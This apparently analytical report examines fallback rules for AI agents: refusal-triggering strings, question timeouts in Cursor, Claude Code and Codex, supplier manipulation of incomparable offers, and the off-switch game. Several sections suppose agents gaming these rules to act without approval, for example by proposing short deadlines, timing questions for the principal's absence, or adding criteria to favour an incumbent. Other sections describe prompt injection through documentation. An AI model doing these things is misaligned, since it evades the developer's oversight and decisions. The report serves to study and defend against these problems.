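Anthropic now sends a category and an explanation with each refusal and advises developers to have another Claude model retry the request. The explanation would probably have shortened Tom's twelve-hour search. But a refusal still arrives as a successful response, so software that monitors only errors will miss it.

### When an outage is cheaper than a mistake

The main defence of stop rules is that an outage often does less harm than a wrong action. Twelve hours of downtime is a nuisance, but Tom's operators would have had a worse problem if the string had let a stranger decide what the agent posted. Similarly, the drone owners in Noh and colleagues' tests would have lost less if a drone ignored false signals and waited than if it flew where an outsider steered it.

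Stopping is the better choice when

q × W > S,

where q is the chance that continuing would be a mistake, W is the harm from that mistake, and S is the harm from stopping. Suppose one in 50,000 crossings without confirmation leads to a crash that costs $500,000. Continuing then costs an average of $10 per crossing. If delaying one person costs 30 cents a minute, a two-minute stop that delays five people costs $3, so the car should wait. But a 41-minute stop in front of a tram with 60 people on board costs $738, and waiting is much worse. Blocking an ambulance could cost far more than that.

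Designers may underestimate S if they base it on accidental stops, because an outsider can choose the place and time where a stop does the most harm. An outsider may also be able to stop many agents at once, and the harm can then grow faster than the number of agents. Traffic can go round one stopped car, but several may close the road and block the crew coming to move them.

The defence also fails when the agent's job is to stop someone else from doing harm, because shutting down the agent can let the harm go ahead. Olejnik gives the example of an automated auditor that reads documents or source code. If a file contained the test string, the audit could end before checking anything, and the record could look as if it had finished normally. Frichette cites malware that contained the string, presumably to stop Claude from analysing the code.

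Olejnik recommends marking such an audit as "assessment incomplete" and checking the file in another way. How the company handles the file in the meantime matters just as much. If it pays invoices unless its auditing agent objects, a dishonest supplier can get paid by stopping the agent. Requiring the agent's approval before payment removes the supplier's incentive, although someone who wants to delay the company's payments would still have a reason to stop the agent.

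## Coding agents whose questions go unanswered

A coding agent edits a developer's files, runs commands and tests the results, sometimes for hours. It may face a choice that its instructions don't settle, such as whether the old name of a renamed function should keep working. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all give their agents a tool for asking the developer a question with a few possible answers. At some point in 2026, all three products let the agent continue when the developer had not answered.

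These behaviors came from a bug and some product decisions, and no documented attack has used any of them. But each one gave the agent a rule to proceed when the developer doesn't answer, which can happen whenever the developer takes a break.

### Questions and permission requests

A coding agent contacts the developer either to clarify what they want, such as which database to use, or to get permission for a particular action, such as deleting a file. In applications that other companies build on Claude, the agent follows a stop rule in both cases. It pauses, and Anthropic tells those companies that the pause can last indefinitely. If the application can't keep running that long, it can save the session, shut down and resume later.

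Codex also treats them separately. When it needs approval for a command or a file change, the developer can accept, decline or cancel. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for companies that build Codex into their own products, lists the contents of such a request, and the list doesn't include a time limit. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a setting that controls whether some prompts from connected tools appear. If the setting blocks a prompt, it counts as refused.

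The timers in all three products applied to clarifying questions, but these can overlap with requests for approval. Codex may ask for approval to use a connected app through the same channel as its questions, with "Accept", "Decline" and "Cancel" as the possible answers. A timer would be more dangerous there, though there are no reports of one expiring on an approval request. A question such as "Should I keep the old customer table or drop it?" is a clarifying question in form, but the wrong answer destroys data. If the developer has already given the agent permission to change the database, that question is the last check before the agent drops the table.

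### Cursor and the skip that nobody made

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A bug report by one of its users, Baillie (2026), *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes an unattended overnight session in which the agent asked four questions at once. About 44 seconds later, the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". Baillie had not touched the computer, and the questions were still on the screen.

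Baillie then ran eight tests over about 15 hours, using four types of question twice each and leaving them all unanswered. Every test ended with the same message, after these delays in hours, minutes and seconds:

| Type of question | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one answer each | 2:35:29 | 1:39:09 |
| Two questions, one answer each | 0:18:28 | 2:19:49 |
| One long question | 0:20:30 | 2:19:06 |
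| Four questions, several answers allowed | 3:17:24 | 2:03:24 |

The pair of questions took over seven times as long in the second run as in the first, so the type of question doesn't explain the delays. A sleeping computer doesn't explain them either, because Baillie was using the computer when two of the messages went out. On another occasion, the agent received the message while Baillie was typing an answer, and the answer was lost.

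Eight tests by one user would be thin evidence alone, but a Cursor employee confirmed the bug in the same thread and explained it. The question depended on a network connection that could drop when idle. The parts of Cursor that handle command and edit reviews check for a dropped connection, but the question tool did not. It therefore ended up with an empty answer, which the software treated as a skip by the user.

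The message attributed a decision to the developer and told the agent to continue, and the agent could not distinguish it from a real skip. A second user in the thread returned to find that the agent had noted the "skip", proceeded with its defaults and finished writing files. An honest agent would have done the same. Checking the message log would not have helped, because the log contained the false message, and an auditor comparing the agent's conduct with the log would have found nothing wrong.

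Cursor's employees described the cause differently. In the thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, one wrote that users couldn't adjust the timeout, and defended treating a timeout as a skip as the best default for most users. There may have been a deliberate timer as well as the connection bug. In June 2026, another employee said in the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user who had opened that thread tested version 3.7.40 by leaving the question alone, typing half an answer, and selecting an option without sending it. The agent received the skip message each time.

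Cursor later told Baillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, and that the question stays open if the connection drops. The company decided against adding the separate timeout message Baillie had requested, because questions should no longer be skipped unless the user skips them. The new behavior removes the known cause, but a separate message would still have been useful, since some other fault might produce an empty answer and the June announcement had already proved premature for at least one user.

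In the meantime, Baillie had worked around the problem by giving the agent a standing instruction to ignore the skip message, ask again in an ordinary chat message and end its turn. An agent that has ended its turn does nothing until someone writes to it, so the instruction replaced Cursor's accidental proceed rule with a stop rule.

### Claude Code's sixty seconds

Anthropic deliberately gave Claude Code a behavior that had arisen in Cursor largely by accident. Version 2.1.198, from the start of July 2026, let the agent continue if the developer had not answered a question within 60 seconds.

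Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who maintains the question tool, explained on Hacker News that the change was made because users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Several commenters recognised the problem, and one described leaving Claude to work for hours and returning to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. Thariq still apologised, writing that the timer should have been optional and that Anthropic should have listed it in the release notes.

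Thariq also wrote that he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but that it had become one for some users. Another commenter gave a reason for this. An agent reads web pages and files that other people wrote, and some of that text may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A question gives the developer a last chance to notice that the agent has gone off course. A short timer is reasonable for the convenience Thariq had built, but he could hardly have seen from the code that developers had come to depend on it for safety.

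Waiting has a downside too. If the agent asks its question five minutes after the developer has gone to bed, a stop rule means the developer loses a whole night of the agent's work, perhaps over the name of a file. By the comparison used earlier, the agent should carry on when the question is about a file name and wait when it is about the customer table, so a single timer for every question is bound to be wrong for one of them.

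Anthropic reversed the change within days. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates the new version to 3 July. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code no longer continues past unanswered questions by default. Developers can still switch on a timer, and TimonWeb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* lists the options as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never.

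Accounts differ on what the optional timer sends to the agent. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, writes that it sends the option that was preselected when time ran out. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), it sends whatever the developer has selected, or no selection if they have chosen nothing, and ignores the option marked "Recommended".

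The two descriptions agree when the developer has selected an option and then left. They may differ when the developer never touched the question, which is probably the usual case. If the software counts a highlighted first option as selected, the agent has in effect chosen the default by writing that option first, and the record shows what looks like the developer's answer. If the software sends nothing, the agent still gets to choose, but the record at least shows that nobody answered.

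### Why a project cannot set the timer

Claude Code reads its settings from several files. One belongs to the user and covers all their projects. Another sits in the project folder, and anyone who downloads the project gets a copy. Tsukuboshi reports that Claude Code accepts the question timer setting only from the user's file and ignores it in the project file.

The likely reason is that a project's author may be a stranger. An author who could set the timer through the project could give everyone who downloaded it 60 seconds to answer, and could also write the documentation that the agent would read before deciding on its own. Anthropic's *Settings reference* gives a similar reason for a less sensitive setting, the menu of available models. Claude Code ignores that setting in project files so that a downloaded project can't relabel the menu.

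Other settings follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic, a project's rules that forbid an action or require a question apply immediately, while its rules that allow an action take effect only after the user says they trust the folder. Anthropic (2026) also changed a feature that lets another device connect to a session, so that a project can prevent the automatic connection but can no longer turn it on. In each case, a stranger can make the agent more cautious but not less. This seems right, although a stranger who can make an agent more cautious can also make it stop more often, as some website owners did to Claude.

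This protection is slightly inconvenient for developers, who can't save a different timer for each project, such as five minutes for a hobby project and none for a client's. They can still choose a timer for a single session when they start it. The protection is also limited because the agent runs on the developer's own computer. Claude Code applies most changes to its settings files while a session is running, so an agent with permission to edit the user's settings file might be able to change its own timer.

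A stranger who could alter the developer's answers would not need a timer. Developers can attach scripts, called hooks, that run automatically before or after the agent uses a tool. Anthropic has stopped hooks that run after a question from replacing the user's answer in cloud sessions of Cowork, another of its products, so Claude now reads the original answer.

### A deadline that the agent proposes

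Codex instead puts the timer in the question itself. Its question tool has an optional field, autoResolutionMs, which holds a number of milliseconds. According to OpenAI's documentation, as cited in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from the software vendor Aident, if the field is present, the program that displays the question may resolve it once that time has passed. The agent fills in the question's fields, so it can propose how long its principal has to reply, but the program is free to ignore the proposal.

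When a developer is using Codex to plan a piece of work, Mercer writes, questions appear with a 60-second countdown, and Codex selects an answer if the time runs out. At the end of July 2026, Codex still had no setting to turn this off, although users had asked OpenAI for one. A commenter in the discussion with Thariq wrote that some users had changed Codex's published source code themselves.

Mercer offers two remedies. The first is a standing instruction to the agent to leave the field out and not to treat silence as approval. Some users say this works, but others still see the countdown, which isn't surprising because the agent may not follow the instruction. The second is a hook that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen, leaving the question and its possible answers unchanged. It works whatever the agent has written, as long as the developer's version of Codex runs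 the hook.

OpenClaw, a separate agent program that can work with Codex, allows ten minutes for approving some of its own operations. This window falls within an overall time limit that the model can't change.

OpenAI has since been testing a different arrangement, described in Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), in which the agent keeps working while its question waits in a corner of the screen. A new question shows a countdown, which disappears as soon as the developer opens the question or starts to type. This avoids the worst fault in Cursor, where typing an answer made no difference. If the developer deliberately skips a question, the agent receives no reply. As of 5 September 2026, OpenAI had not put the feature into a stable release.

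The new design makes the timer less important, but silence may matter just as much, because the developer has to pay to reverse the agent's provisional choice. Suppose the agent asks whether an old function name should keep working, then carries on as if the answer were no. Twenty minutes later the developer answers yes, but the agent has already changed 40 files, and changing them back would cost $20 in computing and checking. A developer who valued the old name at $15 would let the change stand, even though the name would have kept working if the agent had waited.

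For unattended jobs, Vaughan suggests telling the agent not to ask questions, but to take the most conservative interpretation and leave a note in the code where it did so. This gives up the developer's judgement, but the notes are an honest record that lets a person find every such decision the next morning.

### What an outsider could gain

Suppose a company sells a software library and makes $1,000 whenever a developer adopts it. The library's documentation, which coding agents read, heavily praises the product. An agent asks a developer to choose between this library and a free one. If the developer doesn't answer, the agent would pick the paid library 70% of the time, while the developer would pick it 30% of the time. In the earlier formula, D is $700 and P is $300, so the company gains $400 on average whenever the agent decides instead of the developer.

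How often that happens depends on the timer. If 60% of developers fail to answer within a minute, a 60-second timer is worth $240 per question to the company. If only 20% fail to answer within ten minutes, a ten-minute timer is worth $80. With no timer, the company gains nothing when a question goes unanswered and has to persuade the developer.

Unlike someone who jams a drone or puts a cone on a driverless car, the company doesn't have to trigger the fallback, because people leave their desks anyway and the agent's questions go unanswered. An outsider who knows that the agent will decide when nobody answers can put all its effort into influencing that decision. Companies already write web pages with search engines in mind, and writing documentation with agents in mind would be cheap and mostly legal.

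Some of the three products' faults would have been more useful to outsiders than others. Cursor's was probably the least useful. Someone who controlled the developer's network could have dropped the connection, but they would rarely have known that a question was waiting or cared about the answer, and the delay could last anywhere from 44 seconds to three hours. The interference would have been hard to trace, though, because the log attributed the outcome to the developer. Claude Code's 60-second wait was the same for everyone with the new version, so an outsider could learn the rule by seeing it once. In Codex, an outsider could try to influence the deadline with text that persuades the agent to propose a short one. Because its aim is modest, such a prompt injection might be harder to notice than one that asks for something plainly harmful.

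### What the agent could gain

Developers usually train agents to complete tasks, and waiting for an answer delays completion. If training counts a task that is still waiting as a failure, it rewards the agent for proposing short deadlines or asking when nobody will reply. There is no evidence that Codex's agent chooses its deadlines for this reason, and if they are all 60 seconds, that would suggest it doesn't tailor them at all.

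The agent often has the information it would need to exploit the fallback rule. One developer in the discussion with Thariq reports good results from telling Claude that they are going to make dinner and will be away for two hours. Sharing this is sensible, as it would be with a colleague, but the agent then knows when a question with a timer would go unanswered.

An agent can also avoid the question by delegating part of its task. Claude can hand work to a subagent, a second copy that works on its own, but Anthropic notes that subagents can't currently use the question tool. A subagent that faces a choice therefore can't use that tool to ask the developer.

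Codex's design makes checking easier because software can record each proposed deadline. An auditor could see whether deadlines differed on questions where the agent's favoured answer was likely to take effect by default, and whether they got shorter when the developer was away. The record would also have to show who supplied each answer. According to OpenAI, Codex sends the program that displays its questions the same notice whether someone answers a question or the software clears it unanswered, so an auditor with only those notices couldn't tell which had happened.

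## Making options incomparable on purpose

The drones, cars and coding agents described so far fell back on a rule because a link failed, a situation confused them or a question went unanswered. An agent may also need its fallback rule because it can't rank its options, and the people who make those options can cause this. For example, a supplier about to lose a contract can change its offer so that it is no longer clearly worse than its rival's.

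### A supplier that changes its offer

Suppose a company's purchasing agent scores suppliers from 0 to 10 on cost and security, with a lower price earning a higher cost score. The incumbent scores 5 on both, and a challenger scores 7 on cost and 6 on security. The agent adds the two scores after weighting cost by w and security by 1 − w. The company never said how much cost matters compared with security, so the agent admits every w from 0 to 1. As in Wang's proposal, one offer counts as better than another only if its total is higher under every admissible weight. The incumbent's total is always 5 and the challenger's is 6 + w, so the challenger is better.

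The incumbent then improves its security and raises its price, which changes its scores to (4, 7) and its weighted score to 7 − 3w. At equal weights the challenger still leads 6.5 to 5.5, but if only security counts, the incumbent leads 7 to 6. Neither offer wins under every weight, so the two are incomparable, and a status quo rule keeps the incumbent despite its lower unweighted total.

The incumbent kept the contract while charging more. It only needed to score above 6 on security, whatever its cost score. An offer of (0, 6.1) would also be incomparable with (7, 6), so the rule would keep it too.

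P in the earlier formula is zero here because the agent would otherwise have chosen the challenger on its own. If the contract is worth $10,000 in profit after the security work, the incumbent gains all of it under the status quo rule. Even if the agent reaches someone at the company who can decide, the incumbent has some chance of winning a contract it would otherwise certainly have lost.

A supplier might make the same change honestly, because its customers have asked for better security. By the test used earlier, the change counts as manipulation only if the supplier would not have made it had the agent's default action been different. The agent can't tell that from the offer.

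### The other default actions

If the agent chose at random, the incumbent would have a 50% chance of winning, worth $5,000. A rule to proceed with equal weights would pick the challenger. A rule to stop would favor the incumbent, despite sounding neutral, if the existing contract kept running and the incumbent was paid while the agent waited.

Under the worst-case rule, the incumbent's offer counts as 4, its score with all the weight on cost, and the challenger's counts as 6, so the agent picks the challenger. But the incumbent can respond with a levelled offer of (6.1, 6.1), which scores 6.1 under every weight and so beats the challenger's worst case, even though the challenger's offer has a higher total (13 against 12.2) and is better whenever w is above 0.1.

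The company loses less under the worst-case rule than under the status quo rule. To exploit it, the incumbent had to improve both its scores by more than a point, and at equal weights its offer is only 0.4 worse than the challenger's. The offer that exploited the status quo rule was one point worse.

### Narrowing the weights

The challenger beats the (4, 7) offer when 6 + w is greater than 7 − 3w, or when w is above 0.25. The incumbent's move therefore works only because the agent considers weights that many companies would reject. If the company limits w to between 0.3 and 0.7, the challenger wins at every weight in that range, from 6.3 to 6.1 at the low end to 6.7 to 4.9 at the high end, so the status quo rule never takes effect.

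The incumbent can still make the offers incomparable, but it has to offer more. Suppose it keeps its cost score at 4. The security score it then needs depends on the lowest weight that the agent may give to cost:

| Lowest weight on cost | Security score the incumbent must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 7.29 |
| 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 |

With a lowest weight of 0.5, the incumbent has to exceed the challenger's total of 13, and the trick no longer gains it anything.

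To get the range, the company could use methods described by Cailloux and Destercke, which start with every model that might represent a person's preferences and discard the ones that conflict with what the person has said. In this example, one question would be enough: would the company give up one point of security for three points of cost? A yes implies that w is above 0.25, so the (4, 7) offer would fail even if the company had answered the question months before the incumbent made the offer.

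But people's answers depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke report an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach. One cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other cleaned part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people had to supply a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave figures implying that they preferred the complete clean-up. A company that set a narrow range after asking one question in one way would probably be claiming more certainty than it has.

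An agent that learned its weights from the company's past orders could have a different problem. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an AI assistant that assumes complete preferences, because the person may choose differently on different days. The assistant might treat this variation as noise and settle on one weighting. It would then rank the challenger first, and the incumbent's move would fail, but only because the assistant was certain of a weighting that the company is unsure about.

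(Bewley draws a similar connection between the size of the set and the willingness to move. He suggests that entrepreneurs are people with smaller sets of probabilities, so that more ventures look clearly worthwhile to them.)

### False claims and complicated offers

The incumbent could also lie about its security instead of improving it. Starting from (5, 5), it needs to claim a security score of just over 6 if the agent allows every weight, and just under 6.9 if the company has limited w to between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent used only equal weights, the incumbent would need to claim more than 8. Incomplete preferences make small lies more useful because the incumbent only has to make the options incomparable to keep the contract. It can also choose which score to inflate, and security is much harder for the agent to check than price.

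One defence is for the agent to use the last independently audited score until someone confirms the new one. This would delay the reward for real security improvements, but a supplier that has made them can pay for an early audit.

An honest offer may also be hard to rank because it is complicated. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models a decision maker who fully understands an option only if it has at most N different outcomes. They judge a more complicated option by comparing it with simple ones that are never better than it or never worse than it.

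Suppose N is 2, and demand next year is equally likely to be low, medium or high. The challenger would save the company $600 a month in every case. The incumbent's tariff would save $0, $500 or $1,000 a month, depending on demand, averaging $500. A simple offer of $0, $500 and $500 is never better than this tariff and averages about $333. A simple offer of $500, $500 and $1,000 is never worse and averages about $667. The agent can only place the tariff's value between those two averages. Since $600 also lies between them, it can't rank the offers, whereas a flat $500 from the incumbent would have lost to the challenger.

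Valenzuela-Stookey also considers a cautious decision maker, who values a complicated option only as highly as the best simple option that never outperforms it. The incumbent's tariff would then count as $333 and lose, which gives suppliers a reason to keep their offers simple. This caution would also penalise a supplier whose costs really do vary with demand. Software can easily average thousands of outcomes, so its N may be far higher than a person's, but its estimates of how likely each outcome is may be no better.

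Bewley makes a related point about wage bargaining. Even if a firm's owners and workers have the same information and agree on what is fair, they may not know what wage that agreement implies when business prospects are hard to judge. Either side can then misstate its opinion, and no outsider can prove it wrong. Bewley expects this to make simple contracts more valuable.

### What counts as the status quo

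In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) proposed a theory that allows for a bias towards the status quo and includes standard choice theory as a special case. In their later model, from *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), the decision maker first discards every option that isn't appealing from the standpoint of the status quo, then picks the remaining option with the highest utility.

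In the version that fits the purchasing agent, there are finitely many options and the bias toward the status quo is fairly strong, meaning that any option a person would give up the status quo for would be their only choice if they already had it. Masatlioglu and Ok prove that such a person behaves as if they scored the options on several criteria. The person leaves the status quo only for an option that scores at least as high on every criterion, and if several options qualify, they take the one with the highest total.

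This model describes how people choose, and there is good evidence for the bias itself. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Knetsch in which about half the participants picked the first of two goods when they started with neither. When Knetsch gave participants the first good and let them swap it, about 90% kept it.

The model's most useful lesson for designers is that the rule's outcome depends on what the agent treats as the status quo. If the status quo is whatever the incumbent currently offers, the new offer of (4, 7) blocks the challenger, whose security score is only 6. If the status quo is instead the terms in force when the comparison began, which scored (5, 5), the challenger is at least as good on both criteria. The incumbent's new offer is worse on cost, so the agent discards it and switches to the challenger.

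If the agent uses the old terms as a fixed reference, the incumbent's tactic fails even if the agent allows every possible weighting of the criteria. To keep the contract, the incumbent would have to offer at least 5 on each criterion and more than 13 in total, and an offer that good should win. A fixed reference also prevents the terms from gradually getting worse. If the reference changed with each new offer from the incumbent, annual price rises could lower its cost score from 4 to 1 while its security score of 7 still kept the challenger from winning.

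A fixed reference doesn't help if the incumbent's contract was lopsided from the start. If a supplier wins its first contract with (4, 7), only a rival that scores at least 7 on security can displace it. Masatlioglu and Ok describe a variant that would help, in which the decision maker tolerates a set loss on each criterion. With a tolerance of one point, the challenger's 6 is close enough to 7, and the challenger wins the contract because its total is higher.

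Bewley's defence of inertia may not cover this case either. In his strictest version, inertia applies only to alternatives the decision maker had given no chance of appearing. A company that invites offers every year expects some to arrive, so this version would not apply to a challenger's bid.

### Decoys

A decoy is an option added to make another option look better, without expecting anyone to choose it. The incumbent could arrange for a sister company to offer (3.5, 6.5), which is worse than (4, 7) on both criteria but beats the challenger on security. Experiments have often found that people shift towards an option when a decoy like this is added, which is called the attraction effect.

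An agent that followed Masatlioglu and Ok's rule exactly would ignore the decoy unless the decoy became the status quo. They assume that, for a given status quo, adding an option that nobody chooses doesn't change the choice among the others. Suppose the company accepts the decoy, (3.5, 6.5), as a cheap pilot contract. When the full contract comes up, (4, 7) passes because it is better than the pilot on both criteria, and the challenger fails because its security score is below 6.5. The agent upgrades to (4, 7) without comparing that option's total of 11 with the challenger's 13.

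*Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) compared the two effects in people choosing between risky options. The status quo bias was strong enough to turn the average participant from avoiding risk to seeking it, while the decoy had no effect. Other experiments with risky choices have found decoy effects, so the result may depend on the options in this study having more than two possible outcomes. Still, it suggests that an incumbent gains more from being the status quo than from adding a decoy.

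Decoys are more dangerous to an agent that scores offers relative to each other. Suppose it gives the best offer on each criterion 1 and the worst 0, and scales the others proportionally. If the only offers are the challenger's (7, 6) and the incumbent's (4, 7), each gets one 1 and one 0, and they tie. Adding a decoy bid of (0, 6.9), which can't win, widens the range of cost scores and raises the incumbent's from 0 to about 0.57. The incumbent then wins with about 1.57 to the challenger's 1. Scoring every offer on a fixed scale removes the problem.

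### How an agent could do the same

An agent may have its own reasons to keep the incumbent. If its training rewarded finishing tasks quickly, for example, renewing a contract would suit it better than spending weeks changing supplier. It wouldn't need to alter the offers to make them seem incomparable, because it usually decides how to describe them.

The simplest way to make two options incomparable is to add a criterion. Ease of transition is a sensible one, and the incumbent might score 9 on it and the challenger 3. The original offers then become (5, 5, 9) and (7, 6, 3), which are incomparable if every weighting is admissible, even though the challenger scored higher on both of the original criteria. Each score is accurate, so an auditor who checked the figures would find nothing wrong.

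A long list of criteria makes offers incomparable almost automatically. If scores on different criteria are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two offers wins on every criterion is 50% with two criteria, about 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. Real scores tend to move together, so the true chances would be higher, but an agent with ten criteria will usually find at least one that favours the incumbent.

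An agent can also choose between descriptions that mean the same thing, such as saying that a service works 99% of the time or that it fails for more than three and a half days a year. Merchants have long known that such choices matter. Cailloux and Destercke repeat a report that the credit card lobby wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

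Blume and colleagues model this by treating options as short programs written in the decision maker's own language. In their model, a decision maker need not notice that "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" describe the same event. A more sophisticated one has a list of which statements are equivalent. A purchasing agent could do something similar by converting every offer to the same units before scoring it. The two descriptions of the unreliable service would then get the same score, but the conversion would not help with ease of transition, because that is new and relevant information.

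The company can protect itself better by fixing the criteria, scales and weights before the agent sees any offers. An auditor can then recompute the ranking, and could also rerun the agent with the two suppliers' names and roles swapped. If the agent finds the offers incomparable only when the incumbent is about to lose, it probably isn't describing them neutrally.

### Why protection from money pumps doesn't help

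The usual worry about incomplete preferences is the money pump. Bewley's inertia prevents the simple cycle described earlier, but Gustafsson constructs a harder case in *Money-Pump Arguments* that works against an agent that thinks ahead and takes precautions.

Suppose an agent holds contract A and can't rank it against contract B, and that small fees don't change this. A broker has up to four proposals, and makes each one only if the agent has declined the one before:

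1. Keep A for a $10 fee.
2. Keep A for a $20 fee.
3. Switch to B for nothing.
4. Keep A for nothing, or switch to B for a $10 fee.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth and last proposal, where it might accept or decline, since it can't compare A for free with B plus a fee. At the third proposal, declining could leave it with B plus a fee, which is worse than B for free, and couldn't lead to anything better than B for free. A cautious agent would therefore accept B. At the second, the agent is in effect choosing between A with a $20 fee and B for free, so it might accept or decline. At the first, declining could leave it paying $20 for A and couldn't lead to anything it ranks above A with a $10 fee. So it pays the $10, although it could have kept A for free by declining every proposal.

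Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. The argument needs several premises, and Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that conclusions reached this way are not theorems, because the premises may be false. Thornley rejects the premise that an agent should consider only the options it can still reach, and not those it has turned down. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it declined earlier. An agent following this policy would not take B with a fee after declining B without one, so it would keep A at the fourth proposal. It would then have no reason to pay the $10 at the start.

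Thornley also objects to rules that accept only clear improvements, such as a status quo rule. Suppose the agent holds A and someone offers B, which it could later exchange for A+, a better version of A. If the agent considers each swap separately, it refuses B because B is not better than A. It loses no money, but it misses the sure gain of ending up with A+.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, tries to prevent both kinds of failure. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it also avoids sure losses and takes sure gains when its preferences permit it to do otherwise. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans and may follow any acceptable plan unless another acceptable plan available earlier was strictly better. In the last example, it may end with A+ or B, but not A. Petersen proves that agents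 following the rule are unexploitable and opportunistic, even under uncertainty.

In the comments below the article, one reader objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that several plans are permissible at the start, and the same agent might pick a different one if it faced the choice again. Another reader suggested using the agent's starting position to decide between permissible plans, so that an agent that starts with A ends with A+ and one that starts with B keeps B. This would avoid the missed gain, but it would also bring back the status quo advantage that the incumbent supplier exploited.

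None of these rules would have helped the company. A money pump leaves an agent with something it ranks below what it could have had. The purchasing agent never ranked (7, 6) above (4, 7), so by its own preferences it lost nothing by keeping the incumbent. Petersen's rule would permit either supplier. The loss appears only under the weights the company would have used, which the agent didn't know. At equal weights, for example, the company loses one point.

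The incumbent also needed only one change to its offer, rather than the series of trades a money pump requires. An auditor can add up the payments from those trades, but would find in the purchasing agent's record two offers with different strengths and a rule correctly applied.

### Experiments on language models

A purchasing agent built on a language model may have no explicit weights or status quo rule, but several experiments suggest that such models tend towards inaction and respond to how sellers present their products.

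In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. When following a rule conflicted with achieving a better overall outcome, the models recommended inaction more often than the people did. A second experiment, with 474 people, replicated this result and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant acting. A third, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Comparing models with and without chatbot training suggested that this training was the likely cause.

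A model that leans towards inaction may keep an incumbent without a rule requiring it. However, a model that recommends inaction may have ranked inaction first, so the experiments don't show that it found the options incomparable. The bias towards "no" suggests incomparability more strongly, because a model with a firm ranking shouldn't change its advice when only the wording changes. But the bias could also come from a habit of answering "no" that has little to do with the options.

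Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and let AI agents buy from it. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed on which column they preferred. The models avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the shop endorsed. In another test, a second AI agent made small changes to a seller's product descriptions, which sometimes substantially raised the seller's share of purchases.

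That last result is closest to the supplier example, because a seller gained by changing only the description. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models recommended a product more often when its description claimed that other people liked it, and less often when it claimed the product was scarce or exclusive. In both experiments, the sellers made their products more attractive to the model. Neither experiment tested whether a seller could leave the model unable to choose and then benefit from its default.

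Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested models from the GPT, Mistral and T5 families for the decoy effect. They found it in several models, and it was stronger in those trained to follow instructions. These models are now several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

None of these experiments used the small-improvement test. Someone could run it by asking a model to choose many times between the incumbent's (4, 7) and the challenger's (7, 6), then slightly improving one offer and asking again. If the model's choices barely changed, this would be some evidence of incomparability, although a model that ignores small differences would give the same result. Repeating the test with the suppliers' roles exchanged would show whether the model favours whichever supplier is the incumbent.

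Training may make incomparability hard to observe in these models. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers often ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. Training on such choices gives a model many examples of picking one option and few of declining to rank them. The model may therefore name a supplier even when the scores don't justify choosing one. An outsider would then gain more by influencing that choice than by triggering a fallback rule.

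## When an agent gains from its principal's absence

Researchers devised a small game to study off switches. It can be used to calculate how much an agent gains when a fallback rule decides in its principal's place, and to identify which agents would want to avoid contact with their principals.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model mentioned earlier. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or ask a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know what the action is worth to them.

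Suppose the action is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent asks, the principal allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An agent with the principal's values would therefore rather reach the principal than act alone, and would give up as much as 4 to do so.

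Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human's answer is never worse than acting or stopping, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. They assume that the human knows what the action is worth, never makes a mistake, always answers, and loses nothing by answering.

The answer must also depend on what the action is worth. If the two were unrelated, asking could never be worth more than the better of the other two choices. Cursor's false "skip" message was unrelated to the action's worth, because it was an instruction to continue whatever the question was. If every answer had been a false skip, asking would have been worth 2 in the example, the same as acting without asking.

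### An agent with a private reason to act

Now suppose the agent's objective adds a private bonus, b, whenever it takes the action, with or without approval. Training that rewards finished tasks could have this effect. The agent must ask for approval when it can reach the principal, and asking subtracts k from its objective. When it can't reach the principal, a proceed rule lets it act without approval.

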